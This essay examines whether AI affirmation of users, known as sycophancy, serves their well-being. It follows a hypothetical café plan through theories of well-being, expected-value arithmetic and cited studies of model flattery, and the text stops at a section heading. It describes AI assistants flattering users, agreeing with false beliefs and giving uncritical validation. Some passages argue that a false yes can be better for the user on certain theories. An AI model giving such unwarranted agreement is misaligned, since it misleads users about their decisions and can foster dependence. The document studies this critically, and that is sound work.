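# Whether giving users the affirmation they want serves their well-being

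## What affirmation is and what it means for it to serve someone

People ask AI assistants whether they were right in a quarrel with a sister, or whether their half-formed business plan is good. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice. Many such users hope for a particular answer. Affirmation is a reply telling users that they, their belief or their plan are right or good, whether or not they deserve it. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than is warranted, and much of their work measures how often this happens. Whether affirmation is good for the person who gets it is a separate question. The answer depends partly on what happens to people after they receive it, and partly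 on what makes a life go well, which philosophers disagree about.

### Dana's café

In a hypothetical case, Dana wants to leave her job and put her savings into a café. She describes the plan to an assistant and asks it to tell her the plan is a good idea. If staying in her job is worth 0 to her, a café that succeeds is worth +100 and one that fails is worth -60. She believes the chance of success is 80%, but the evidence, such as local rents and how similar cafés nearby have done, supports 30%. With these stakes, the café is a good bet at 80% and a bad one at 30%.

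Small changes to the story change what a yes could do for her, so it helps to have four versions.

| Version | What is true | What is left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | The evidence bears out her 80%. | Whether to open the café |
| False belief | Her plan rests on the 80%, and the evidence supports 30%. | Whether to open the café |
| Conflicting aim | The café may well succeed, but its hours would cut against her deeper aim of more time with her children. | Whether to open the café |
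| Closed café | The café has already closed, and she asks to hear that it was a good idea. | Nothing |

Merit here means how good the plan is on the evidence, and luck does not change it. At Dana's own odds, a sound plan fails one time in five, and it still deserved a yes. Three in ten cafés like the one in the false-belief version do well, but their success would not show that the owners had been wise.

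### Four things a warm reply can do

A warm reply to Dana could include four different kinds of statement. "No wonder you are worn out" acknowledges a feeling. "You're right, a café on that street would do well" agrees with a belief. "Hand in your notice" approves a plan. "You have a real gift for this" praises the person. Only the last three are affirmation, because acknowledging the feeling leaves open whether her belief or her plan is any good. The belief should be judged by the evidence, the plan by its odds of success and everything else Dana wants, and the praise by what she has shown she can do.

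Psychotherapists routinely distinguish between feelings and beliefs. In dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which combines acceptance of patients with pressure on them to change, "validation" means taking a patient's emotion seriously. The training material in Psychotherapy Academy's *Validation in DBT* distinguishes this from agreeing, approving or condoning. Skyland Trail's *Validation in DBT*, from a treatment provider, likewise has the listener recognise the emotion without accepting every fact or belief that comes with it. Palo Alto University's *Validation in DBT* warns clinicians against validating straight after a problem behaviour, since that could keep the behaviour going. These are teaching pages, so they show how clinicians use the word but aren't evidence that the practice works.

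A reply can be sycophantic without mentioning any belief. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) gives the example of a user who is furious with a colleague and is told they are absolutely right to be that angry. It classes this as affective sycophancy because the reply endorses and intensifies the anger, though it confirms no distorted belief. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for well-being, attributes such replies to training. If the people who rate replies reward affirmation, models learn to treat emotional support and agreement as the same thing. Its most alarming examples come from press reports of frightened users who kept receiving confirmation of the interpretation that frightened them.

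Agreement, approval and praise also don't always occur together. Cheng and colleagues imagine a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong". A reply that the user did nothing wrong contradicts the stated belief but approves the action, and may well be what the user hoped to hear. The beliefs at stake also often go beyond plain facts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists moral judgments and users' views of themselves alongside factual claims, and singles out the tendency to build on one-sided accounts of absent people. If Dana adds that her boss has always held her back, the assistant has only her account to go on.

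The separation also seems to hold inside the models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied activations, the numbers a model computes between prompt and reply. They found that agreement with a false claim and praise of the user corresponded to different directions in the activations, and that pushing the model along one direction hardly changed the other behaviour. Their main tests used sums and simple facts, which are very different from life advice, though the pattern held on two harder benchmarks. Training a model to stop agreeing with errors may therefore leave its flattery unchanged.

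Treating these behaviours as one thing has already confused the research. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed widely on which behaviours count. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They readily recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but were close to neutral about language that only conveys deference. In two benchmarks the review describes, Google's Gemini models were the most sycophantic on a test of whether models give way to factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on a test of social affirmation in advice. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things, so a study of one kind of affirmation may tell us little about how another kind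 affects people.

### Why a deserved yes can still be uncritical

Uncritical validation is affirmation that a person would have received whatever the merits of their belief or plan. A single reply can't show whether affirmation is uncritical, because a friend who would object to a bad plan and a friend who never objects would both approve of a good one. To find out whether the yes Dana received was uncritical, one would have to give the assistant the same hopeful request twice, once with evidence for 80% and once with evidence for 30%. If it says yes both times, both answers are uncritical, including the one the evidence supported.

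What the second friend cannot give her is information. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a plan is sound after hearing a yes are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(yes | sound plan) / P(yes | unsound plan).

If a yes is certain whether or not the plan is sound, the ratio is 1, and hearing it should not change Dana's estimate. If she does not know that the yes was certain, she may take it as support and grow more confident for no reason, even when the plan is sound.

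Most published definitions draw the boundary elsewhere. The 2025 study of activations counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is false, as when a model agrees that 18 − 12 = 5. This makes for clean experiments on arithmetic, but it counts all agreement with true claims as genuine, even if the model would have agreed with a false one. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer to the idea of insensitivity. It requires no factual error, only that affirming the user has displaced independent judgment, and it exempts warmth, empathy and real agreement that don't displace that judgment.

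Insensitivity is harder to measure than to define. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) had around 1,000 participants read accounts of conflicts with AI replies at five levels, from critical to glorifying. Participants rated, among other things, whether the assistant would have agreed even if the user had clearly been in the wrong. But a reader who sees one reply can only guess how the assistant would reply in a different case, so this question records an impression. The five levels measure how much validation a reply contains, which is different from insensitivity because mild validation can be automatic and strong validation can be deserved.

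The better method is to vary the merits and see how the reply changes. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) did this by giving models contributions of differing quality from users of differing apparent ability, since a five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more enthusiasm than an engineer who does the same. For each case they estimated the praise it warranted, W, scored the praise the model gave, P, and counted the excess as max(0, P − W). For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the least deserving tenth of cases to 8.12 in the most deserving tenth, while the praise it gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The estimates of warranted praise rest on the judgment of two of the researchers, with whom two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the general pattern is that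 praise rises only weakly with merit. Validation can therefore be uncritical to different degrees, the extreme being validation that ignores merit entirely. Praise that varies too little with merit is too high for poor work and too low for good work, but the formula captures only the first error because it counts any shortfall as zero excess.

Dana did ask for her yes. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI, excludes flattery that the user explicitly requested, for instance by asking the assistant to be a "hype person". That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether an assistant has misbehaved, but it does not settle whether the yes did Dana any good. Her request also does not make the reply depend any more on the merits of her café.

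### Better for her, compared with what

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is good for a person in itself. Health clinics use the word more narrowly. The moral worth of Dana's choice and its effect on her employer bear on her well-being only where they make her own life go better or worse.

Much of what a yes might bring Dana is good only as a means. Courage to sign the lease, for example, is valuable if the café is worth opening and harmful if it is not. The pleasure of reading the reply is more plausibly good in itself, and some theories of well-being count it as such. How well Dana is doing at a given moment also differs from how well her life goes as a whole, since a yes could give her a happy evening but lead to a bad decade. Some philosophers add that the order of events matters, so that a life that improves is better than one that declines,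 even if both contain the same total good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so none of this settles what an assistant ought to do. Someone who thinks the yes is bad for Dana can still hold that she is entitled to ask for it and get it.

A yes serves Dana's well-being only if it leaves her better off than she would otherwise have been, so the judgment depends on what would have happened instead. She might have received a candid reply that kindly stated the plan's merits and problems as the evidence shows them, a neutral list of considerations, or a reply that challenged her at every step. She might also have asked nobody. In the false-belief version, suppose a harsh challenge would only have made her more committed to the plan. She opens the café either way, and the yes at least spares her the hurt of being challenged.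 The same yes looks much worse compared with a candid reply that would have moved her from 80% towards 30%. In the closed-café version, no decision depends on the answer, so it is easy to improve on a cold list of her mistakes. It is much harder to improve on a candid reply that admits the odds were poor and credits what she did well.

Experimenters also have to choose what to compare affirmation with. In one of their studies, Cheng and colleagues compared replies that took the user's side with replies that followed the majority of human readers, who had judged the user to be in the wrong. A difference between the two groups could come from the agreement, the disagreement, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral AI, which presents several perspectives and takes no side. Two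 of its studies also include a challenging AI, which questions the user's view. All the AIs had the same instructions on tone, so friendliness should not account for the differences. But a neutral AI isn't candid, because it gives no verdict even when the evidence points firmly one way. A persona in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) comes closest to candor. It was instructed to judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason.

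### The theories in outline

Once the comparison is fixed, we still have to decide what counts as better. According to hedonism, only the balance of pleasure over pain matters. According to the simple desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's actual desires are fulfilled, whether or not fulfilment feels like anything. Dana's pleasure in the reply counts directly in its favour under hedonism, and her wish to hear it does so under the simple desire theory.

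An informed-desire theory defines her well-being by what she would want, or want for herself, if properly informed, so the 30% matters. According to value-fulfilment theory, her life goes well when she succeeds, over time, by values that suit her and fit together, so the children matter even if the café thrives. Other views treat endorsement, a person's own acceptance of something in their life as valuable, as central. On these views it matters, among other things, whether that acceptance rests on true beliefs.

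Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for Dana whether or not she wants them, so a comforting falsehood can leave her worse off even if she never finds out. Hybrid theories hold that such things benefit her, but only if she also wants them or takes some pleasure in them.

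## Theories on which feeling good or getting what one wants is enough

In the false-belief version of Dana's story, the later consequences usually make a candid reply better for her, even on hedonism and the simple desire theory. These look like the theories most favourable to affirmation, since she asked for a yes and enjoys hearing it, but on both theories, everything that happens to her later also matters.

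### Pleasure over a whole life

The simplest form of hedonism comes from Jeremy Bentham. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that a pleasure or pain matters according to its intensity and duration, and that a life is better the more its pleasure outweighs its pain. The pleasure of reading a yes may be intense, but it lasts an evening or so. If the café fails, Dana could face months of worry and years of regret about her savings. So a hedonist has to judge each reply by what it leads to, rather than approve or reject affirmation in general.

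If the plan is sound, a candid assistant will also say yes, and its reply will please her about as much as an uncritical one. In the false-belief version, the yes gives her a pleasant evening but leads her into a venture that will probably go wrong. If the café would keep her from her children, the loss for a hedonist depends on how much she would mind at the time, so an owner so absorbed in her work that she rarely missed them would lose little. Hedonists have most reason to prefer unconditional warmth in the case of the closed café, because no decision depends on the reply and only the pleasure counts. Researchers have run trials of several weeks to study how large that pleasure is and whether it lasts.

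Critics of hedonism will find the closed café case troubling. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they believed it was all real. He thought it would be a mistake to plug in for life, because we want to do things as well as experience doing them. Falsely telling Dana "it was a good idea" is similar on a small scale, because it gives her the experience of having planned well when she didn't. Hedonists can answer that distrusting pleasant illusions is itself useful for getting pleasure, since people who devote themselves to real projects tend to enjoy life more than people who chase enjoyment, and that this may explain why the intuition against the machine is so strong. But if Dana never doubts the reply and it has no other effects, a hedonist still has to accept that the false comfort was better for her than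 a less pleasant truth.

The answer also depends on what pleasure is. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) held that satisfying a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive feeling in common. He thought they are alike in that we want them while we have them. On the view he called preference-hedonism, the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers, knowing what both are like. His example is Freud, who turned down painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking clearly in great pain to a muddled euphoria. If Dana would likewise rather spend the evening thinking hard about rents than enjoy a pleasant feeling she half distrusts, the candid reply gives her the better evening, whatever happens to the café.

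Heathwood (2006) argues in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that the best version of hedonism and the best version of the desire theory are the same, because pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire. Philosophers usually treat the two theories as rivals, and their standard forms do conflict, mainly over things that Dana never notices.

### What it takes to fulfil a desire

On the simple desire theory, a desire is fulfilled when what the person wanted is the case. Heathwood points out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that the person need not know about it or feel anything. Parfit gives the example of someone who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If they deceive him and he never finds out, his experiences are the same as if they had been honest, so a preference-hedonist sees no harm. On a desire theory, the deception is bad for him because he did not get what he wanted.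 Similarly, Dana wanted the café to be a good plan, and a yes can leave her thoroughly satisfied even if it isn't one.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, states the theory precisely. Fulfilling a desire of intensity *i* is worth +*i* to the person, frustrating it is worth −*i*, and the value of a life is the sum of these values. The person must still want the thing while they have it, so a yes does Dana no good if she no longer cares about it when she gets it. Only basic desires count, meaning desires for something for its own sake. Suppose a skier wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a trip there. If it snows after she cancels the trip, the snow doesn't benefit her.

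This last condition could mean that a yes has no value for Dana. If she wants to hear it only because it would be evidence that the café will work, the yes is like the snow, and an automatic yes isn't even evidence. But the condition is open to doubt. Heathwood describes a father who wants to see As on his son's report card. The father may want them only as a means to something else, yet getting them seems good for him. The same may well be true of Dana's wish to hear a yes.

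### Four desires behind the request

Her request can express at least four desires. The theory counts each of them separately, and they need different things to be true.

| What Dana wants | What would fulfil it | Effect of an uncritical yes |
|---|---|---|
| To hear "yes" | The assistant says yes | Always fulfils it |
| To be right | The plan is good on the evidence | None |
| To win approval because she is right | The assistant says yes because the plan is good | Never fulfils it |
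| The plan to succeed | The café does well | Only through what she does next |

Uncritical validation reliably fulfils only the wish to hear "yes". No reply can fulfil her wish to be right about the café, since that depends on things like local rents. If she instead wants true beliefs about the café, a candid reply that lowers her confidence from 80% towards 30% helps, and uncritical validation makes this harder. Her wish for the café to succeed depends on customers, and the reply affects that only if it gets her to open or changes how she runs the place.

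A user may want an assistant to approve her plan on its merits. If the assistant would have approved any plan, her desire is unfulfilled even if the plan is sound, because the approval did not depend on the plan's merits. A candid assistant might have given her what she wanted using exactly the same words.

Adam Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that people naturally desire "not only praise, but praiseworthiness", by which he meant deserving praise even if nobody gives it. Someone can do excellent work that no one notices, or get applause for bad work. Uncritical validation gives Dana praise without making her more praiseworthy. Smith thought blame works the same way, and that we dread deserving it as well as receiving it. If Dana's real fear about the closed café is that she was reckless with her savings, an automatic "it was a good idea" spares her the blame, but she still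 deserves it if she was reckless.

Smith's claim about human nature surely fits some people better than others. For a desire theorist, all that matters is how strongly this particular user wants to hear kind words and how strongly she wants to have earned them. If she wants the kind words and doesn't care whether she has earned them, automatic affirmation gives her everything she wants.

### How much hearing "yes" would have to matter

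At 30% the café is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12, compared with staying in her job. At the 80% she believes in, it would be worth +68, which explains why she is so keen. On the desire theory these figures stand for the balance of fulfilled over frustrated desires in each outcome, leaving aside her wish to hear yes. Let hearing yes be worth *w* to her and a refusal −*w*, in line with the rule that a frustrated desire counts as much against a life as a fulfilled one counts in its favour. Suppose also that she opens the café if the assistant says yes and stays in her job if it is candid. Then

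affirmation = *w* − 12

candour = −*w*

and affirmation is better only if *w* − 12 > −*w*, which means that *w* must exceed 6.

Dana loses 60 if her café fails, so hearing yes would have to matter more than a tenth as much as losing her café and her savings, which is a lot for a single reply. On Heathwood's version of the theory, the value of getting something depends on how intensely the person wants it and how long they both want it and have it. Dana might want her yes very badly, but she will not savour it for long, while losing her savings could frustrate her desires for years.

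Her wish to win approval because she is right doesn't change this result, since the plan is unsound and neither reply can fulfil that wish. If the plan were sound, both assistants would say yes and she would open the café either way, but she would have earned only the candid assistant's approval. If earned approval is worth *v* to her and its absence −*v*, the candid assistant would serve her better by 2*v*, even if the two replies were identical.

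Candour might also fail to change her mind. If she stays in her job with probability *q* after a candid reply, and otherwise opens the café, candour is worth −*w* − 12(1 − *q*), and affirmation is better whenever *w* > 6*q*. With an even chance that she listens, the threshold falls to 3. If she never listens, affirmation is better however little she cares about hearing a yes. The other doubtful assumption is that a refusal is as bad for her as a yes is good. In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, Heathwood (2022) asks what is bad in itself for a person if desire satisfaction is good, a question philosophers have tended to neglect. If missing out on the yes is not bad for Dana at all, and candour does change her mind, candour is worth 0 instead of −*w*, and the threshold doubles from 6 to 12.

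If Dana was glad of the reply afterwards, that would not show it was the better one. Parfit imagines choosing between an evening at home with *King Lear* and a party, when he would be glad of either choice. If being glad proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. He needs to compare how strong his fulfilled desires would be in each case. Dana, too, might be glad of whichever reply she got, the yes or the candid one. A user's satisfaction with one reply is therefore poor evidence that a different reply would have served her less well.

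### Desires that are bad to fulfil

According to the simple theory, fulfilling any desire makes a person better off. Many philosophers reject it because people often want things that are bad for them, and fulfilling those desires does not make them better off. Heathwood calls such desires defective, and he includes ill-informed, irrational, pointless and artificially aroused ones. Dana's wish for a yes looks like a good example of one.

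Heathwood replies that "better off" has two meanings here. He imagines being thirsty and wanting to drink from a river, unaware that the water is polluted. Drinking is bad for him all things considered, because the resulting illness will frustrate many of his other desires. To find out whether it is bad in itself, he compares two stretches of life that both end before any illness begins, one in which he has a dry throat and longs for water and one in which he has had his drink. The one with the drink is better, so fulfilling the desire is good in itself but bad all things considered, as the simple theory implies.

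Dana's sum has the same structure. If two evenings end before she signs anything, the one in which she hears yes is better by 2*w* than the one in which she doesn't. The yes is the wrong reply only because of the −12 that comes later. A desire theorist can therefore oppose the yes without claiming that her wish to hear it was worthless. Unlike theories of idealised desire, this argument doesn't depend on a guess about what she would want if she knew the real odds.

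In 2005 Heathwood still thought that the simple theory was probably false, but for a different reason. Some desires are about things so remote from us that it is hard to see how fulfilling them could benefit us. Parfit describes feeling strong sympathy for a sick stranger and wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. The recovery fulfils Parfit's desire, but it hardly makes his own life go better. Parfit's solution is to count only desires about one's own life. Another is to count a desire's fulfilment only if the person is aware of it.

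The two solutions lead to different verdicts on affirmation. Dana's desire to earn approval by being right is about her own life, so on Parfit's solution an automatic yes frustrates it even if she never suspects that the yes was automatic. On the other solution, an automatic yes is as good for her as an earned one, as long as she can't tell them apart. But that solution also implies that an affair does no harm to a spouse who never learns of it, which some philosophers refuse to accept, as Heathwood acknowledges.

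### When affirmation creates the wish for more

So far, Dana has wanted affirmation before getting it. But affirmation might also create new desires, which is a problem for any theory that adds up fulfilled desires. Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which becomes very painful if you don't meet it within an hour, but he will give you all the supplies you need. The injections bring no pleasure, and the rest of your day goes on as before. You would rather not be an addict, but that preference is much weaker than the desires you have every morning. If well-being is the sum of fulfilled desires minus frustrated ones, he has made your life better, which Parfit finds implausible.

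The same thing can happen to Dana. Suppose *w* is only 1, so that candour is worth −1 and affirmation −11, but the first yes leaves her wanting another just as strongly every morning, and the assistant always gives it. After *n* mornings, with the café no better than before, affirmation is worth *w* − 12 + *nw*, so it overtakes candour on the eleventh morning.

Parfit shows that the theory can't be repaired by ignoring every desire that the person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain desperately wants to be out of that state and would prefer not to have this desire, so on the repaired theory the pain would not be bad for them. He proposes instead to count only global preferences, which concern one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. If you prefer not to become an addict, you have already taken the morning injections into account, so they don't count a second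 time. Dana's case would depend on whether she wants to be someone who looks for an assistant's approval every day. If she doesn't, getting that approval can't outweigh her preference, however many mornings she gets it. If she sees nothing wrong with it, a global theory gives no reason to object on her behalf.

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that the drug example is possible. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, wanting an experience while having it makes it pleasant, so an injection you want as it happens must be pleasant. With that pleasure included, the case resembles craving a morning coffee and always getting it, and only the word "addiction" makes it sound bad. Heathwood also asks why a global preference should take priority. A severe religious upbringing might leave someone with a lasting wish to be free of innocent pleasures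 they enjoy every day, and it seems better for them to enjoy the pleasures and live with the wish. Some people also have no global preferences at all.

The coffee and drug examples both assume that the supply never runs out and that there are no side effects. Whether daily affirmation is more like the coffee or the drug depends partly on whether it meets these conditions, and it may not. If Dana starts to want the same easy agreement from her sister and her bank, many of her new wishes will go unmet. When a fraction *f* of them come true, *n* new wishes add *nw*(2*f* − 1) to her total, which is a loss if fewer than half do. She may also make more decisions like the one about the café, each with its own expected loss.

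The replies would also have to appeal to Dana. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, counts only desires in which the person is genuinely attracted to something, not mere dispositions to pursue it. He cites Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees switched off, but gains nothing from doing so. If Dana keeps asking late at night whether the café is a good idea after the answers have stopped appealing to her, she is in much the same position, and another yes adds nothing to her well-being.

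Some desire theorists count only the desires a person already has, so creating a desire and then satisfying it doesn't benefit her. On that view, Dana doesn't benefit from the extra mornings of affirmation, because she didn't want them when she first asked about her café. But once she does want affirmation each morning, getting it seems better for her than not getting it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that her new desires don't count.

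### Where the simple theory favours the yes

Even without new wishes, the simple theory sometimes favours uncritical validation. In the closed-café version, nothing depends on the reply, so the −12 drops out and a yes beats a refusal by 2*w*. The same is true if Dana is going to open the café regardless. If the stakes were low, and she only wanted to hear that she had picked a good colour for the walls, a poor choice might harm her less than the approval benefited her. A user who wants a yes badly enough may also have a *w* above 6 even when the plan is bad.

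But people who want a yes usually also want an honest answer, say with strength *d*. In the case of the closed café, a false yes is then worth *w* − *d* and an honest refusal *d* − *w*, so the false yes is better only if Dana wants a yes more than she wants honesty. A candid reply that admits the odds were poor and credits her hard work might also give her some of the kindness she hoped for, which would make the false yes even less likely to be the better answer.

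That leaves the user who really does care more about hearing the words than about whether they are honest. The theory implies that hearing them is good for her, which may seem to count against the theory. Heathwood faces the same problem with John Rawls's famous example of a person whose only desire is to count blades of grass. He accepts that she is well off if she gets to count them. He suggests that her life bothers us because it does badly on other scales we care about, such as achievement and excellence. A defender of the simple theory could similarly say that a user who is content with empty praise may be in an undignified position but is not worse off.

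A critic might object that this makes the theory too easy to defend, since its defenders can assign any apparent harm to a scale other than well-being. Heathwood answers that philosophers routinely separate well-being from virtue and achievement, and that his theory could still turn out to be false, as he thought remote desires showed. His defence is convincing for the closed café. An owner who wants a kind word, knows that it is no more than that and has nothing left to decide gets something she values and gives up nothing she cares about. The defence is much less convincing for the eleven mornings, when Dana's total rises because the assistant has changed what she wants. Few people who cared about her would think that this made up for the café. A defender of the theory then has to give up the simple sum, as Parfit did, or insist that eleven enjoyable mornings can outweigh a bad bet with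 her savings.

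## What the user would want if better informed

Informed-desire theories hold that our lives go well when we get what we want, but they count only the wants we would have if we were better informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood and could leave the monastery to work as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what those lives are like, so he stays, though one of them might have suited him better. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives a simpler example of someone who would love pineapple but doesn't want any because they have never tasted it.

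Dana's well-being therefore depends on what she would want if she knew about the 30%. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed the best-known versions of this idea, which can imply different answers about whether a false yes is good for her.

### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt imagined confronting a desire with the relevant information repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive the process and irrational if it would not. Sennett points out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading. Brandt kept only the parts of therapy that work through facts and logic. He excluded the influence of someone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation.

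These exclusions rule out most of what a flattering assistant does. "You have a real gift for this" is evaluative language and also works as a reward, so if it strengthens Dana's wish to open the café, that doesn't show the wish is rational. Her wish also hasn't failed the test if a harsh reply shames her into giving up the café and keeping her job. The test depends on how she would feel after picturing, several times and in detail, the rent falling due in a slow February and the nearby cafés that have closed.

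Brandt applied the test to what people want for its own sake. Dana may want a place of her own in that way, and discouraging facts about one street needn't change that. Her wish to open this café now, with these savings, depends much more on its chances of success. A candid reply could therefore end her interest in the plan without changing her wish for a place of her own.

Her wish to hear a yes may rest on a mistake about the café, a mistaken belief that the assistant would have objected to a bad plan, or both. If she learned that the yes was automatic, she might still want it as a kind word, and an informed-desire theorist would not object.

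Sennett's strongest criticism concerns desires that facts can't change. By Brandt's definition, someone who eats compulsively while fully aware of the dangers has a rational desire, and so does an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and his job. Brandt accepted that some desires learned early in life would pass his test because nothing can remove them. A user's desire for reassurance would also pass if she asks for it every night, knows that the answer is automatic and still craves it. Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that facts don't affect. That describes her craving better, but it doesn't settle whether satisfying it is good for her. Brandt's test doesn't settle this either, because it only corrects ignorance and she already knows the relevant facts.

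### Railton's better-informed self

Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of himself and his circumstances. The result is A+. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the passage and notes that Railton designed the account to avoid the known error of judging what is good for people as they are by what they would want for themselves under ideal conditions.

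If Dana already knew the odds, she would not want to be told them, so a candid reply would have no value under a theory that counts only what she would want for herself if informed. Railton's version avoids this result, because an informed Dana could well want the actual Dana to find out. Heathwood cites a similar example from James Griffin, who might love caviar if he had trained his palate but would not benefit from being given it now.

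Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that this informed self can't want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, so its wishes for me are limited by the information it could reliably convey. While Dana believes the 80% figure, it would be irrational for her to lose interest in the café. She would first have to learn about the rents and the closures, and a candid reply is one way to learn about them.

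Theories that appeal to what a user would want if better informed must explain why those wishes should have more authority than the ones she has. David Enoch raised this problem for all such theories, using the example of a watch. It makes sense to check the battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, there would be no error to correct. Similarly, if desires make things good for us, it is hard to see why anyone should correct them first.

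Sobel answers that a misinformed desire is, in a sense, for the option as the person falsely imagines it. If Dana says yes to a café only because she wrongly believes it has an 80% chance of success, she is approving a café that doesn't exist, which is why an informed-desire theorist gives her approval so little weight. Sobel also denies that informed wishes must feel foreign to the person. We ask local people which restaurants are good because we expect to like the places they have discovered, and it would be odd to refuse their advice because we don't yet want the food.

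### When the mistake changes the decision

If *p* is the chance of success on the evidence, opening the café is worth

100*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 160*p* − 60

compared with 0 for staying in her job. This is above zero when *p* exceeds 37.5%. Dana will open the café if she goes on believing 80%, so a candid reply that she heeds saves her whatever she would have lost on a bad bet.

| Chance on the evidence | Value of opening | What heeding a candid reply saves her |
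|---|---|---|
| 20% | −28 | 28 |
| 30% | −12 | 12 |
| 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | +20 | 0 |
| 80% | +68 | 0 |

If the true figure is 30%, affirmation leaves Dana 12 worse off in expectation. If it is 50%, her belief is still badly wrong, but she should go ahead anyway. An uncritical yes and a candid one would then lead to the same decision, so an informed Dana would have little reason to prefer either. A candid assistant would still correct the figure while approving the plan, which could help her with smaller decisions, such as how much of her savings to keep back. So a false belief doesn't by itself make affirmation harmful. It affects the main decision only if the true and believed figures fall on opposite sides of 37.5%.

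People can also choose wrongly because they are too pessimistic. Suppose another would-be owner believes her chance is 20% when the evidence supports 50%. Without encouragement she stays in her job, so a yes that gets her to open is worth 20 to her. An automatic yes would help her as much as a candid one. But an assistant that always says yes would also encourage someone who believes her chance is 20% when it is really 30%, leaving her 12 worse off on average.

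The threshold also depends on the stakes. If Dana could try out her idea with a market stall, worth +40 if it did well and −10 if it failed, she would need only a 20% chance of success to break even. At 30%, the stall has an expected value of +5. An informed Dana would probably prefer that to both the café and her job, and she is more likely to think of it after a reply that covers the problems than after a plain yes or no.

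On this theory, what is good for Dana depends on what she values as well as on the odds. She might care about having tried, whatever happens. If that is worth more than 12 to her, and would still be worth that much once she knew the facts, opening a café with a 30% chance of success is good for her. An assistant that treated 37.5% as a fixed threshold would be replacing her attitude to risk with its own.

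### When encouragement improves the odds

The calculations so far use a fixed chance of success, but that chance may depend partly on Dana's effort. If encouragement made her work harder and raised the chance from 30% to 40%, the café would be worth 40 − 36 = +4, slightly more than her job. An informed Dana who knew this about herself might want encouragement. The effect would have to be fairly large, because with an increase of less than 7.5 percentage points the café would still be worth less than her job.

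Brandt's and Railton's versions can lead to different conclusions here. Suppose Dana's extra effort comes only from believing the 80% figure. Vivid exposure to the facts would destroy that belief, and without the extra effort her chance would fall back to 30%. She would then no longer want to open the café, so her wish to open it fails Brandt's test. On Railton's version, the informed Dana knows the true odds but doesn't pass them on to the actual Dana. She can see that the actual Dana would do better with the illusion and could want her to keep it, so a falsehood can be the better reply. Shemmer's restriction might rule this out, because a false figure isn't information that an informed self could reliably convey.

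Confidence can help this much only when the outcome depends on things Dana controls. It might help her persuade a lender or get through a quiet first winter, but it can't lower the rent or bring more people down the street. Encouragement could make a real difference if most of the cafés nearby closed because their owners gave up too soon, rather than for lack of customers. Her own doubts would also have to be holding her back. Someone who already believes in an 80% chance has few doubts left to remove, so she stands to gain much less than the gloomy owner.

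Confidence can also increase how much an owner loses if she fails. An owner who is sure of success may skip the cash reserve, or keep paying the rent for months after she should have closed. At a 40% chance of success, the café is worth opening only if failure costs less than 40/0.6, or about 67. If the encouragement that raised the chance also raised the loss from 60 to 70, the café would be a bad bet again.

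In many cases a candid reply could be just as motivating. An assistant might tell Dana that about three in ten cafés like hers succeed, explain what the successful ones did and point out which of those things she already does well. If this motivated her as much as the false yes, she would get the +4 without the false belief. Uncritical validation has an advantage only where the extra effort depends on believing the falsehood.

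The calculation changes once she has signed the lease. If she can no longer avoid the risk, raising the chance by ten percentage points is worth 16 to her, whether it rises from 30% to 40% or from 10% to 20%. The assistant then has a stronger reason to encourage her, though she still has to decide when to stop.

### Could anyone be fully informed?

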